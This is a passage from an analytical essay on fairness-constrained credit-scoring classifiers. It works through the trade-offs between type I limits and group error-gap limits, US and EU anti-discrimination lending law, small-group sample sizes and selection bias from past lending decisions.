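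Such a conflict shows that group $b$ can't do much better unless the bank accepts more defaults or finds better data. If the bank raises $\alpha$ from 10% to 15% and applies no fairness limit, group $b$'s type II error falls to 23.0% and group $a$'s to 2.1%. Group $b$'s error falls more than four times as much as it does under the gap limit, but the bank lends to 28% of group $b$'s defaulters instead of 18%.

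The best argument for keeping the gap limit is that it gives the bank a stronger incentive to predict well. Hardt and colleagues defend their criteria partly because they shift the burden of poor prediction to the decision maker, who can respond by predicting better. Suppose the bank buys data that reduce the standard deviation of group $b$'s scores from 3 to 2. Without a fairness limit, its overall type II error drops from 18.2% to 8.2%, a gain of 10 points. With the gap limit, it drops from 26.2% to 8.5%, a gain of nearly 18 points, so the limit almost doubles the bank's reward for learning more about group $b$. This defence works only if such data exist and the bank can afford them. Otherwise the limit continues to burden the good payers in group $a$, and the bank cannot improve its predictions in response.

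### Unequal risks behind one limit

The NP constraint applies to all defaulters together, so it can hide a large difference between groups. The NP-EO oracle lends to less than 0.1% of the defaulters in group $a$ and 20% of those in group $b$, while the pooled rate is 10%. If half of each group would default, 22.5% of the loans in group $b$ default, compared with 0.1% of those in group $a$.

It isn't obvious which group this wrongs. If a loan benefits even someone who will default on it, the bank is being generous to the defaulters in group $b$. If default ruins people, the bank is exposing those defaulters to a harm from which it shields the defaulters in group $a$. Equal opportunity doesn't settle the question, because it compares only good payers.

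Equalized odds would also require similar type I errors. Suppose each of the two error rates may differ by at most 10 points between groups, and the overall type I error must still be at most 10%. The bank then has to cut group $b$'s type I error to 15%, which raises the type II errors to 28.3% in group $a$ and 38.3% in group $b$. It also has to raise group $a$'s type I error to 5%. Because the bank can identify group $a$'s defaulters almost perfectly from their scores, it can do this only by lending at random to about one in twenty of the applicants in that group it would otherwise refuse, and about three quarters of those loans would go bad.

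Here too, capping each group's type I error works better than limiting the gap between groups. If the bank sets the cap at 15% and keeps the 10-point limit on the type II gap, it still refuses 28.3% and 38.3% of good payers in the two groups, but it makes no random loans and its overall type I error is 7.5% instead of 10%.

### Group cut-offs and the law

To apply the cut-offs from OP or MP, a lender has to look up an applicant's group before it decides. US lending law forbids this for race and sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *Rules concerning evaluation of applications* (2017), a lender "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law provides otherwise. This rules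 out the NP-EO oracle for those attributes, as well as the plain NP oracle in the two-group example, which uses the group only to interpret a noisy score correctly.

Age is an exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as it doesn't count against elderly applicants, and a lender may consider age in order to favour them. A lower cut-off for elderly applicants therefore looks permissible, unlike one for women.

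Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", usually called disparate impact. A neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet with less disparity. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deleted this test and stated that the Act does not provide for it. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. The ban on considering race and sex did not change.

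NP-EO's logic is similar to that of the old disparate-impact test, though it is not itself such a test. One can treat the type I limit as the business need, and the search for a smaller gap within that limit as the search for a less disparate alternative. Under the new rule, lenders no longer have a reason under ECOA to make that search.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statute, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" a trait and, in the agency's reading, does not refer to effects. It is also concerned that liability for disparities pushes lenders to consider race to avoid them. Opponents replied that the agency gave no example of this, and that intent is hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The two sides disagree about whether correcting a disparity is itself discrimination, which no statistical result can settle.

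The rule may also affect methods that use the group only in training. Neutral criteria remain unlawful if they act as proxies for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. A court might apply this wording to a model that doesn't take the group as an input but whose developers gave more weight to refusals in one group, though such weights don't by themselves turn a feature into a proxy. Special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders reserve loans for people who would otherwise go without, are also more limited now, because for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

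Many US lenders also don't know which groups their applicants belong to. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, explains in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* that lenders generally may not ask for this information except for purposes like monitoring compliance. Without it, a bank can't set a limit on the gap between groups or check whether it meets one. The bank could estimate group membership from other data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau declined requests to confirm that lenders may use such estimates to test their own compliance.

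The law is still unsettled. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' side. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second such suit. Disparate-impact claims can also still be brought outside ECOA. The Supreme Court upheld them in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Fourteen state attorneys general have said they will keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, according to Smith (2026), *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are suing to block. The industry argues that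 lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices and that federal law bars such choices, according to Romero (2026), *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

In the European Union, directives from 2000 and 2004 forbid discrimination by ethnic origin and by sex in access to goods and services. They also cover indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification, so EU law keeps a counterpart of the test that the CFPB dropped. Separate cut-offs by sex would probably fail a legal challenge, since the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption for sex-based insurance premiums in 2011. Under the consumer credit directive of 2023, which applies from 20 November 2026, lenders may not use ethnic origin or other sensitive data to assess creditworthiness. The AI Act of 2024,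 as adopted, lets developers of high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which covers testing a classifier by group but not using group membership to make decisions.

A lender that must ignore group membership can still aim for a small gap between groups, but Hou and Zhang warn that a very strict limit can leave a group-blind classifier with no useful predictive power. In the two-group example, a bank with a single cut-off on the score would have to raise it to 3.61 to reduce the gap to 10 points. It would then refuse 34.8% of the good payers in group $a$ and 44.8% of those in group $b$, so both groups would do worse than with separate cut-offs. A more elaborate group-blind rule might do somewhat better.

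### Small groups

OP guarantees the type I limit by splitting the tolerance $\delta$ among the groups. With $m$ groups, each needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(\delta/m)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

held-out defaulters. At $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$ the requirement grows as follows.

| Groups | Held-out defaulters in each group | Held-out defaulters in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 72 | 144 |
| 3 | 80 | 240 |
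| 5 | 90 | 450 |
| 10 | 104 | 1,040 |
| 20 | 117 | 2,340 |

The number of held-out defaulters needed per group rises slowly as groups are added, so the main difficulty is finding enough of them in the smallest group. Splitting people by both sex and five ethnic categories makes ten groups. In the Taiwanese card data, a group that made up 2% of the 30,000 clients and defaulted at the average rate would have about 132 defaulters. Of these, 66 would be held out, which is too few even with two groups.

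When a group barely has the minimum number of held-out defaulters, the bank refuses more of its good payers. With 72 held-out defaulters, the cut-off is the highest score among them, and the group's average type I error is 1.4%, compared with about 4.4% for a group with 5,000. If the scores in both groups follow the worked example from the first section, the bank refuses about 58% of the good payers in the small group and 38% of those in the large one, although the groups differ only in size. Limiting the gap to 10 points would then force the bank to refuse at least 48% of good payers in the large group.

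Some of this is avoidable, because the groups' tolerances only have to add up to $\delta$. A bank can give the small group 4.5% and the large one 0.5%, as long as it fixes the split in advance. The small group then needs 61 held-out defaulters instead of 72, and the large group needs 104, which it easily has. Merging small groups also reduces the requirement, but the merged limit no longer protects each group separately. MP's pooled limit has the same weakness, because a group with 2% of all defaulters hardly affects the overall rate, whatever its own rate is.

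### Outcomes that the bank never sees

The guarantees apply to recorded outcomes, and a bank records outcomes only for people it lent to. Its old lending policy can therefore affect a new classifier. Suppose two groups are identical, with scores following $N(0,1)$ among defaulters and $N(2,1)$ among good payers, but the bank used to lend to people in group $a$ with scores above 0 and to people in group $b$ only with scores above 1.5. It now runs the umbrella algorithm in each group with a 5% limit and unlimited data on past loans.

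| | Group $a$ | Group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threshold | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| Threshold from past loans | 1.96 | 2.71 |
| Type II error measured on past loans | 47.2% | 65.6% |
| Type II error among all good payers | 48.4% | 76.2% |

The defaulters on file in group $b$ all scored above 1.5, so the top 5% of them scored very high, and the algorithm sets a very strict threshold. Both groups' type I errors are safely below 5%, but the strict threshold denies loans to good payers in group $b$, as the old policy did.

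Limiting the gap in measured error between the groups addresses only part of the true gap, and it does so by raising group $a$'s error without lowering group $b$'s. With a limit of 10 points, the bank raises the threshold for group $a$ until the measured error there is 55.6%. The true errors are then 56.6% for group $a$ and 76.2% for group $b$, so the true gap is almost 20 points when the measured gap is 10.

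In this example the type I limit at least holds, because the old decisions used the same score as the new ones. It can fail if the old decisions used something else. If loan officers used to turn away high earners whose jobs looked insecure, the defaulters on file earn less than defaulters in general, and a model that scores applicants by income would get too low a threshold.

The cleanest remedy is for the bank to make some loans regardless of score and use only those to set the threshold. Training can still use all past loans. If 22% of applicants default, about 270 such loans should yield the 59 defaulters needed for a single limit, and about 650, split evenly between two groups, should yield 72 in each. The bank loses money on many of these loans, and those losses are part of the cost of measuring its error rate.

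Random lending doesn't help when the recorded outcome is biased. If a bank offers struggling borrowers in group $a$ a new repayment plan more often than those in group $b$, similar people end up with different labels. Equalising type II errors on those labels treats the unequal help as a difference in creditworthiness. Fan and colleagues warn that mis-measured proxies can mislead anyone who tries to maximise social welfare directly. Their own constraints depend on recorded default, so the warning also applies to those constraints.

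### Who should choose the limits?

Fan and colleagues contrast two ways to bring social goals into an algorithm. A social planner maximises a welfare function, which requires measuring preferences that are hard to measure. A regulator sets a constraint and lets the firm pursue its own objective within it. They choose the second approach and let the bank set $\alpha$. The conflict between efficiency and equality then raises the type II error, which they assume matters less economically. That may be true for the bank, but an applicant who is refused a loan they would have repaid may disagree, and has no part in choosing $\alpha$.

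They suggest using published credit card delinquency rates as a guide to choosing $\alpha$. These rates have to be converted first, because a delinquency rate is a share of loans, while $\alpha$ limits the share of defaulters who are approved. To have 3% of its loans default, a bank in the worked example needs an $\alpha$ of about 1.3% if half of its applicants would default and about 25% if a tenth would. So a bank can't defend its choice of $\alpha$ by pointing to an industry average.

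The cost of a limit is also easy to overlook. In the Taiwanese data, moving from the ordinary random forest to the 10% limit avoids about 118 defaults per 1,000 clients but turns away about 500 people who would have paid. The bank comes out ahead only if an average default costs it more than about four good customers are worth. That could well be true for credit cards, where one default may wipe out years of profit from another client. But the bank has to make this comparison to justify its limit, and cost-sensitive learning requires the same comparison at the start, so a limit is easier to state than a cost but not much easier to justify.

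Limits make it easier to hold a bank accountable. An outsider with labelled cases can check whether the bank lends to more than 10% of defaulters or refuses one group far more often than another, but can't tell from outcomes alone whether the bank really believes that a default is 3.6 times as bad as a lost customer.

The case for a public body choosing $\varepsilon$ is that the bank has little reason to choose a small one. The public body should consider $\alpha$ too, because with a strict $\alpha$ and noisy scores, a tight $\varepsilon$ mostly levels down, and a looser $\alpha$ may help the worse-off group more than any $\varepsilon$ would. It could ask the bank to report both error rates for each group under several pairs of limits, including no fairness limit, and require caps on each group's error where the gap limit only adds refusals. These reports would supply some of the measurement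 that Mittelstadt and colleagues find missing. The bank should produce the figures from data not used to set the final thresholds, since the guarantees assume that $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ were fixed before anyone looked at that data.
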